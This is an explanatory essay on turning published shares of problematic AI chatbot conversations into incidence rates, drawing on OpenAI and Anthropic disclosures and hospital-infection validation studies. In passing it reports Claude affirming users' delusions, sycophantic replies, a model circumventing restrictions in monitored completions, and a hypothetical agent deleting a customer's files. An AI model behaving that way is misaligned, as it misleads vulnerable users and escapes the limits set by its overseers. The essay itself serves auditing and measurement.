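The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's October 2025 blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI looked for signs of three problems and reported how common they were by user and by message.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
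| Suicidal planning or intent, explicit only | 0.15% | Not given |
| Suicidal ideation or intent, explicit or implicit | Not given | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are weekly period prevalences, so each user counts at most once. In the message figures, someone who sends 200 messages showing signs of mania counts 200 times.

The suicide figure for messages (0.05%) has a broader definition than the one for users (0.15%). Some of those messages probably come from people who express suicidal thoughts without an explicit plan, and the 0.15% doesn't include them. The news site DIGIT misreported the 0.05% as a share of conversations. If every conversation had ten messages, and each affected conversation had one flagged message, 0.05% of messages would be 0.5% of conversations.

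For psychosis and mania, the definitions appear to match, so the two figures can be compared. Dividing 0.01% by 0.07% implies that the average affected user has one flagged message for every seven messages the average user has. If the average user had 28 messages a week, the average affected user would have four flagged ones. But those four could come from one evening or from four different days, so the ratio doesn't give a duration.

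Because these figures describe the state of users, an auditor estimating how often ChatGPT responded badly would also need its failure rate in real conversations of this kind. OpenAI says an update cut failures by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem, but doesn't give the rate before or after. It gives failure rates only on test conversations, such as 8% for the new model on those related to psychosis and mania. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying 0.01% by 8% would therefore not give the share of real messages that get a bad reply.

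OpenAI also warns that detecting a useful share of real cases means accepting some false positives, but it doesn't publish the error rates. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000 each week, false alarms would make up 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. If it had no false alarms but missed half of the affected users, the true share would be 0.14%. The categories overlap, so adding 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15% would count some people more than once.

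### From a weekly share to new cases

The people who have an episode at some time during a week are those already in one when the week begins, plus those whose episode begins during the week. Let λ be the number of onsets per week, D the mean duration in weeks and w the length of the window. By Little's law, λD episodes are in progress at the start. Another λw begin during the window, so the total is λ(D + w). Dividing by the number of users gives

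period prevalence = incidence × (mean duration + window),

where incidence is the number of new cases per user per week. The formula assumes a steady state and no more than one episode per user in the window. It also explains an earlier result for the invented deployment, where 1,200 onsets an hour, a mean duration of 0.181 hours and a one-hour window give 1,417 affected sessions.

Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's CEO put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million when the company published its figures. The Australian Psychological Society puts the 0.07% at 560,000 people. Dividing that number by D + 1 gives the number of new cases per week.

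| Assumed mean duration | New cases per week | New cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 560,000 | 29 million |
| One week | 280,000 | 14.6 million |
| Four weeks | 112,000 | 5.8 million |
| One year | 10,600 | 550,000 |
| Ten years | 1,100 | 56,000 |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not an estimate of how many people develop psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figure is compatible with anything from 29 million new cases a year, if different people show signs each week, to almost none beyond the original 560,000, if the same people do. A "new case" here means the first appearance of signs in someone's chats, so a person who has had psychosis for years and opens a ChatGPT account today would count as new.

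Knowing how long episodes last may still not be enough, because the signs may not appear every week. The table divides 560,000 by five because a four-week episode normally touches five calendar weeks. If the person shows signs in only two of those weeks, the correct divisor is two, and the estimate of new cases rises from 5.8 million a year to 14.6 million. This could easily happen. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge across separate conversations, where a later one may look harmless without the earlier context.

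OpenAI could narrow the range by also publishing how many people showed signs at any time in a four-week period. By the formula, this number equals λ(D + 4) and the weekly number equals λ(D + 1), so the difference is 3λ whatever the duration. If the four-week number were 896,000, subtracting the weekly figure of 560,000 and dividing by three would give 112,000 new cases a week. The calculation requires numbers of people rather than shares of users, because more people use ChatGPT over four weeks than over one. It would overestimate new cases if signs came and went, or if different users were wrongly flagged each week.

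An auditor also shouldn't apply the 0.07% to today's users, because both the users and the models have changed since OpenAI measured that share. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users, so applying the old share would imply at least 700,000 affected people.

### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Figures based on whole conversations are easier to convert into incident rates. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1,499,397 randomly sampled interactions on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model screened out conversations unlikely to be relevant, and a larger one rated the potential for distortion in the remaining 110,233 from none to severe.

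The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", such as when Claude confirms a user's delusion of persecution. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of those sampled. The researchers extrapolate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

If the researchers drew conversations with equal probability and read each one to the end, 0.076% is a cumulative incidence, and multiplying it by the number of conversations started gives the number affected, regardless of how long the conversations lasted. A random sample of messages would overrepresent long conversations, and the severe cases that involved persecution ran to about 30 to 50 exchanges or more. If severe conversations averaged 40 exchanges and all conversations averaged five, 0.6% of randomly drawn messages would come from a severe conversation.

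Conversations that continue for days complicate the extrapolation. The paper doesn't state whether the sample includes conversations that began before 12 December. If it includes every conversation active during the week, a conversation spanning ten calendar days could have started on any of 16 dates and been included, compared with seven for a one-day conversation. If all the severe conversations lasted ten days and nearly all the others lasted one, severe conversations would make up about 0.033% of conversations started, and the estimate of 76,000 a day would fall to about 33,000.

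The multiplier can cause a similar error. If "100 million daily conversations" means conversations active on a given day, a ten-day conversation counts ten times. The researchers also may not have seen how unfinished conversations ended. Missing those endings would lower the estimate, because most of the reality distortion patterns they found involved escalation during the conversation.

Sampling error is about 6% in either direction, but classification error could be much larger. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that figure includes any moderate conversations that the model rated as severe. The researchers analyzed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, which suggests that about 6,000 were moderate. If a tenth of the truly moderate conversations had been rated severe by mistake, they could account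 for more than half of the 1,140 rated severe.

The screening step, by contrast, lowers the estimate. In a check on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it removed 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion in ordinary traffic, the corrected prevalence would be 0.086%. That share may not apply, though, because the rated conversations were a different mix. The screener removed 78% of them, compared with 93% of the main sample.

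Sharma and colleagues stress that they measured the potential for harm. They looked separately for evidence that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, and found evidence of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, which would be 48,000 a day at the same scale. This figure is probably too low, because many people never return to a chatbot to describe what they did next. The researchers checked moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the 0.048% isn't a subset of the 0.076%.

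Neither number measures how many people were affected, because the study analyzed each conversation separately. Measuring that would require linking conversations by user, as with the week-long delusion described earlier.

They also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, this trend comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of rated conversations with a problem can rise even if incidence doesn't. Suppose 1% of all conversations have a problem and users rate every kind equally often, so the share among rated conversations is also 1%. If models improved and users, with fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, rated problem-free conversations half as often, that share would rise to about 2%. The researchers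 mention this possibility, along with changes in who uses Claude and how much they disclose, and don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

### Newer disclosures

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also reports a share of conversations, but with a different sampling unit. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and "filtered for unique users", which left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic (excessively agreeable or flattering) in 9% of them, and in 25% of conversations about relationships.

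If the filter kept one conversation per user, a heavy user was still more likely to be in the sample than an occasional one, but could be counted only once. The 9% is therefore between a share of conversations and a share of users. Multiplying it by the number of guidance conversations started in a month would give the correct number of sycophantic ones only if heavy users got sycophantic replies as often as everyone else.

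Figures for agents often use a much smaller unit, such as the completion, which is a single output from the model. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card (Anthropic's published safety document) for Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in under 0.01% of completions. As with Anthropic's tool-call study and OpenAI's deployment simulation, this figure doesn't give the share of whole jobs or conversations affected. With 200 completions per job, up to 2% of jobs could have a violation.

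Data on duration are rare. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users, which also says that fewer than 2% use the chatbot for more than three hours straight. At 15 minutes a day, about 1% of teenage users would be in a session at an average moment. If 2% spent three hours on ChatGPT every day, they would account for at least 3.6 of those 15 minutes, or about a quarter of all teenage use. Long sessions would therefore make up a much larger share of a snapshot than the 2% of users who have them. These figures measure how long teenagers use ChatGPT, and problems within a session may be much shorter.

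Other recent publications report test results. Transluce, an AI research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Real user data from OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulations more realistic. MentalHealthBench tests how well models respond to realistic conversations about mental health. To convert a failure rate from either test into an incidence, an auditor would need to know how often real users start each kind of conversation.

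The Anthropic Insights pilot comes closest to counting incidents directly. Anthropic has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions written by outside researchers. A yes-or-no question, such as whether Claude pushes back at any point, gives a cumulative incidence, while a question about how many times something happens gives the number of events per conversation. A researcher could ask how many separate times Claude began to affirm a delusion, which would count onsets without estimating durations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each used a sample of about 250,000. METR's sample covered only coding sessions from consumers who had agreed to share their data, so its results may not apply to other users.

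| Disclosure | Unit | Measure | What an incidence would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on personal guidance | Conversations, filtered by user | Roughly a cumulative incidence | The share before filtering and the number of conversations started |
| Claude Mythos Preview monitoring | Completions | Upper limit on prevalence per completion | Completions per job and how violations cluster |
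| OpenAI's report on teenagers | Users | Duration of use | A count of problems |
| Anthropic Insights | Conversations | Cumulative incidence or events per conversation | The number of conversations started |
| Transluce and MentalHealthBench | Test conversations | Failure rate or score on a test | How often real users start such conversations |

### What a disclosure must state

A reader who wants to convert a published share into an incidence needs the following information:

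- **Sampling unit:** whether the company drew moments, messages, conversations or users, how it drew them, and whether it filtered the sample afterwards.
- **Window:** the dates, whether conversations that began earlier count, and whether the classifier read each conversation to its end.
- **Definition:** what counts as the problem, whether it describes the user or the model, and how long a gap must be before a recurrence counts as new.
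- **Totals:** how many items the company inspected and flagged, and how many conversations started or users were active in the same period.
- **Detection errors:** the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for the unit in the headline figure, and whether the company has already corrected for them.
- **Duration:** the average time, number of messages or number of weeks for which one episode is detectable. A share of complete conversations doesn't need this. For a share of weekly users, the company could instead report how many of the people it flagged had shown no signs in the preceding months.
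- **Model versions:** which models were running, and when each one was introduced.

Companies should also explain changes to their methods between reports. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools evolve. If OpenAI's next report listed signs of psychosis or mania in 0.05% of weekly users, readers wouldn't know whether fewer users were affected or OpenAI had tightened its definition. Running the old and new classifiers on the same week of conversations would show how much of the change came from the classifier.

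## How accurate has the conversion been when checked?

Some hospitals survey their patients on a single day and also record every new infection throughout the year, so researchers can check the conversion against a direct count. In published comparisons, the converted rate has ranged from a quarter of the counted rate to more than ten times the counted rate, and some estimates have been negative. Most of these comparisons use Rhame and Sudderth's formula, which multiplies prevalence by the average stay and divides by the average time from infection to discharge.

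### The closest matches

For *Converting Incidence and Prevalence Data of Nosocomial Infections* (2001), Gastmeier, Bräuer and colleagues surveyed the surgical and intensive care units of eight German hospitals three times. Of the 2,169 patients surveyed, 6.8% had a hospital-acquired infection at the time. In a separate eight-week study of 2,882 discharged patients, the average stay was 9.8 days, and infected patients stayed an average of 14.1 days after the infection began. The formula gives 6.8% × 9.8/14.1, or 4.7 infections per 100 patients. The direct count was 4.3 per 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 5.2.

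This is probably the best evidence that the conversion can work, because it rests on many cases. But the durations came from the same study that counted the infections, so the researchers already had the answer they were trying to estimate. They also could not convert the data for two of the eight hospitals. They conclude that the mathematical relationship holds approximately, but advise against using it in practice.

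In a Turkish study, the converted estimate was 60% too high, although the paper reports a near-exact match. Ustun, Hosoglu and colleagues (2011), in *The accuracy and validity of a weekly point-prevalence survey*, surveyed a university hospital every Wednesday for 48 weeks and also visited the wards daily to count new infections. They report an estimate of 2.41 and a count of 2.42, both "per 1,000 admissions", but the two figures have different units. The formula gives 2.41 per 100 patients, while 2.42 is the rate per 1,000 patient-days (602 infections over about 249,000 patient-days). The hospital treated 40,100 patients, so the count was 1.5 per 100 patients.

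The prevalence behind the estimate is also doubtful. Ustun and colleagues report 5.42%, but their surveys recorded 1,287 infections among 37,466 patients, which is 3.4%. Using 3.4% would lower the estimate to 1.53 per 100, very close to the count. So the formula may have worked well in this hospital, but the match between 2.41 and 2.42 is a coincidence.

An AI auditor could easily make the same mistake. The invented deployment has 1.19 incidents per 1,000 sessions and 1.20 per 100 session-hours. These rates measure different things, but their similar values look like independent confirmation of each other.

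### Estimates based on one or two cases

*From Prevalence to Incidence*, the Serbian study published in October 2026, compares a one-day survey with a year of continuous surveillance in two wards.

| | Surgical intensive care | Orthopaedics |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients in the survey | 2 of 17 | 1 of 40 |
| Estimated infections per 100 admissions | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Infections counted during the year | 51 of 920 patients | 4 of 1,668 patients |
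| Counted infections per 100 admissions | 5.54 | 0.24 |
| Estimate divided by count | 0.96 | 10.7 |

The researchers attribute the good result in intensive care to stable admissions and long-lasting infections. They attribute the bad result in orthopaedics to having only one infected patient, whose stay largely determined the durations in the formula.

Chance is a simpler explanation for both. If the formula were exact, the intensive care unit would have an average of 2.1 infected patients among 17. The team would find exactly two in about 29% of surveys. If the team had found one or three, the estimate would have been 2.6 or 7.9, respectively.

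In orthopaedics, the count implies that about 0.23% of patients are infected at any moment. A survey of 40 patients would then find nobody infected about 91% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. With the durations used in the study, the next possible estimate is 2.6, so any estimate would be either zero or at least ten times too high. The durations were not the main cause of the error, since the infection would have had to last 73 days instead of 6.8 to bring the estimate down to 0.24.

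The study checks whether each estimate falls within the 95% interval around the count, but this ignores the survey's own margin of error. Converting the prevalence intervals gives 1.5 to 15.4 infections per 100 admissions in intensive care and 0.4 to 13.3 in orthopaedics. The second range overlaps the interval around the orthopaedic count (0.09 to 0.62). The count may also be too low, because the researchers suspect that routine surveillance missed some surgical infections that appeared after discharge.

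So the comparison provides little evidence about the formula's accuracy in either ward. Two patients are far too few to support the study's conclusion that converted surveys can safely replace continuous surveillance in intensive care.

AI audits of rare problems have the same weakness. An auditor who read 1,000 live sessions from the deployment would find about two episodes, as few as in the Serbian intensive care unit. A ward has a limited number of patients, but the auditor can read more sessions.

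### Durations that were too long

Vicentini, Ricchizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the prevalence to incidence conversion method for healthcare associated infections*, studied four Italian care homes. One-day surveys found three infections among 203 residents. A year-long study of 147 residents counted 160 infections, or 3.53 per 1,000 resident-days. Converting the survey results gave an estimate of 0.86 per 1,000 resident-days, 24% of the counted rate.

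The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.03 to 2.03, so the study is too small to support the method or to reject it. Because the interval includes 1, the researchers conclude that their results support the method, but the converted rate could also be as low as 3% of the true one.

The estimate seems to be low mainly because the assumed duration was too long. At the time of the survey, the infections had lasted a median of nine days. The researchers doubled this to 18 days, as Suetens and colleagues had done in their European survey. In the year-long study, the median infection lasted seven days. Using seven days instead of 18 raises the estimate to 2.22 and the ratio to 0.63.

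Chance could explain the rest. At the counted rate, with infections lasting seven days on average, about five of the 203 residents would be infected at any time. Finding only three would not be unusual. The steady-state assumption is also doubtful, because 63 of the 160 infections were COVID-19, which tends to arrive in waves, and the survey found no cases of it.

The researchers had suspected that infected residents were often in hospital or dead by the time of a survey. This can't explain much of the gap, because only 11 of the 160 infections led to a hospital stay and one contributed to a death.

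One proposed alternative is to use the median elapsed time without doubling it, which would give a ratio of 0.49. This is an improvement for these care homes but not a general solution, because even undoubled elapsed times are too long when durations vary as widely as they probably do in AI sessions.

### Problems that appear after the session ends

Meijs, Ferreira and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of surgical site infections cannot be derived reliably from point prevalence*, compared surveys with continuous records from 58 Dutch hospitals between 2007 and 2011. The records covered 90,337 operations and 2,502 surgical wound infections. The formula failed here for a different reason: doctors diagnosed only a third of those infections before the patient went home.

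The formula assumes that infections begin in hospital. It calculates their duration as the average stay of infected patients minus the average time from admission to infection. A patient who goes home after five days and develops an infection on day 12 contributes minus seven days. With enough such patients, the average duration becomes negative, and so does the estimated incidence. Jamaladin, Ferreira and colleagues report mostly negative estimates in *Can incidence of surgical site infections (SSI) in hospitals be predicted* (2013), an earlier analysis of data from the same surveillance network.

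Meijs and colleagues found that only five of 82 estimates fell within the 95% interval around the counted incidence. For one hospital, the estimate was 105.5 infections per 100 operations, while the counted incidence was 7.1.

Excluding infections diagnosed after discharge helped, but still only 29 of 70 estimates fell within the interval. Small counts probably explain many of the remaining failures. The surveys found 517 infections, or about six or seven per estimate, and a count of six has a standard error of about 40%, so even an exact formula would often give estimates outside the interval.

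The researchers also tried to predict incidence with a statistical model that combined prevalence with length of stay, gender and differences between hospitals. It explained only about a quarter of the variation in total incidence. In the earlier analysis by Jamaladin and colleagues, adding prevalence to the best model did not improve it.

AI sessions have the same problem if the operator includes harm discovered later. If an agent deletes a customer's files during a three-minute session, and the operator dates the incident to the customer's complaint two hours later, the formula would give a duration of about minus two hours. Dating the incident to the delete command would fix the calculation. But if the only sign of the harm is outside the transcript, such as a user acting on bad advice the next day, a snapshot of live sessions cannot detect it.

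### Low estimates in French hospitals

*From Prevalence to Incidence* also cites a study of two French intensive care units in which the estimated incidence was 24.5% and the counted incidence was 51.4%. That study is Berthelot, Garnier and colleagues' *Conversion of Prevalence Survey Data on Nosocomial Infections to Incidence Estimates* (2007), which covers 1997 to 2002. Its abstract emphasises a more favourable result, that the estimated and counted incidences both fell over the period. An estimate that is always half the true figure can still show a trend correctly. An AI auditor could also use such an estimate to track a trend, but only while its error stayed constant.

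The Serbian researchers suggest the formula may fail in intensive care because it assumes a patient's infections are independent, when they often share causes such as severe illness, a long stay or invasive devices. Repeated episodes in a long AI session may also share a cause, such as a flawed instruction at the start. If auditors count each affected session once but count every episode in the logs, the estimate will also be too low.

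In *Estimation of the Cumulative Incidence of Hospital-Acquired Bacteremia From Prevalence Data* (2005), Gbaguidi Haore, Muller and colleagues found three times as many bloodstream infections as the formula predicted. According to the Serbian study, they concluded that the method was invalid because the risk depended on patients' existing illnesses instead of their time in hospital. That alone would not invalidate the conversion, because Little's law does not depend on why infections begin.

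The mismatch described earlier between what the survey counts and what the duration measures could produce an error of this size. If a bloodstream infection is active for ten days but the patient stays in hospital for 30 days after onset, dividing the prevalence of active infections by the 30-day stay would give a third of the true incidence. It is unclear whether this happened in the French study, but an AI audit could contain the same mismatch.

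### A test on AI logs

None of the AI studies discussed so far compares a rate converted from a snapshot with a count of onsets. OpenAI's deployment simulation compares predicted rates with actual ones, but both rates are the share of replies that show a problem.

An operator with complete logs could run the comparison without any new audits. Meijs and colleagues did something similar when they used their infection records to calculate what a survey would have found on each day of a month. Prevalence varied substantially from day to day, even nationally. AI logs would allow the same calculation for any minute:

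1. Choose two weeks of timestamped logs. Include sessions that were already in progress at the start, and follow every session to its end.
2. Define an episode, including how long a gap must be before a recurrence counts as new. Then have a classifier mark the start and end of every episode, and count the onsets.
3. Draw several thousand random moments. For each one, list the live sessions and the episodes in progress, and hide everything that happened later.
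4. Convert each artificial snapshot into an onset rate, using every duration estimator under consideration.
5. Compare the results with the onsets counted in the hour before each snapshot.

If reading every session is impractical, the operator can use a random sample of session starts. The classifier does not need to be perfect, because the snapshot and the count use the same labels and the test therefore isolates errors in the conversion. But a classifier that reads a whole transcript may recognise a problem at an earlier point in the session than an auditor could have at the time. The operator should therefore repeat part of the test with transcripts cut off at the snapshot.

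In the invented deployment, where the true count is 1,200 onsets an hour, the test would give roughly these results:

| Source of the duration | Estimated onsets per hour | Standard error of one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| True mean, from earlier logs | 1,200 | 82 |
| Mean elapsed duration | 469 | 38 |
| Mean elapsed duration, doubled | 234 | 19 |
| Median elapsed duration, doubled | 236 | 25 |
| Grenander estimator, in whole minutes | 1,200 | 270 |
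| Equal mix of Grenander and mean elapsed | 670 | 70 |
| Episodes followed to their end, weighted by inverse duration | 1,200 | 245 |

The least accurate methods give the most consistent estimates, so an operator who compared only their spread would choose one that is wrong by a factor of five. Zacher and colleagues tested their own mix of estimators by simulating surveys of 1,000 to 200,000 patients and comparing the results with those from the full European survey. This shows how sample size affects the estimate, but not whether the full survey's estimate was right. For an AI system, complete logs would provide the incident count needed to check that.

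The first row of the table helps locate the cause of a failure. If the true mean duration gives the right rate but elapsed durations do not, the problem is the duration estimator. If the true mean also gives the wrong rate, the operator should look for changes in traffic or a mismatch between the definitions used for the snapshot, the duration and the count.

The operator should also compare the results in three breakdowns, since errors can cancel in the total:

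- **Session length:** An estimator might be too high for chats and too low for agent jobs. An auditor doesn't know how long a live session will last, so any grouping used in the conversion itself should rely on information available at the snapshot, such as the type of product. Final lengths are still useful for diagnosing errors afterwards.
- **Hour:** In the earlier example with three-hour episodes, the morning and evening errors cancel, so a test of the daily average would miss both.
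- **Model version:** The hours just after a release need their own comparison, because the new version's long sessions have not had time to go wrong.

### What would count as success

The operator should set the pass mark before seeing the results. A reasonable standard would be an average estimate within 10% of the count over the two weeks, and within 25% in every breakdown with at least 100 onsets. The German hospitals would meet the first requirement, with an error of about 9%. These thresholds are judgement calls, and an operator who needs to detect small changes would want stricter ones.

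An auditor may have only one snapshot, so the conversion needs to be reliable for single snapshots as well as accurate on average. The 95% intervals calculated from single snapshots should contain the counted rate about 95% of the time. If they contain it only 60% of the time, auditors who rely on them will be overconfident, even if the estimates are correct on average.

The conversion should also do better than assuming last month's counted rate still applies. OpenAI's simulation did not beat a similar assumption overall for GPT-5.4. If incident rates barely change, an old count may be more accurate than a new snapshot. The test should therefore include at least one model release, to see whether the conversion detects a real change.

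An estimator that fails these tests could still be useful for comparing versions if it is always wrong by the same factor. For such comparisons, the operator might require each version's ratio of estimate to count to be within 10% of the average ratio across versions.

The operator should then repeat the test on later logs that were not used to choose the estimator. Each type of problem needs its own test, because a method that works for hour-long episodes of flattery may fail for file deletions that take nine seconds.
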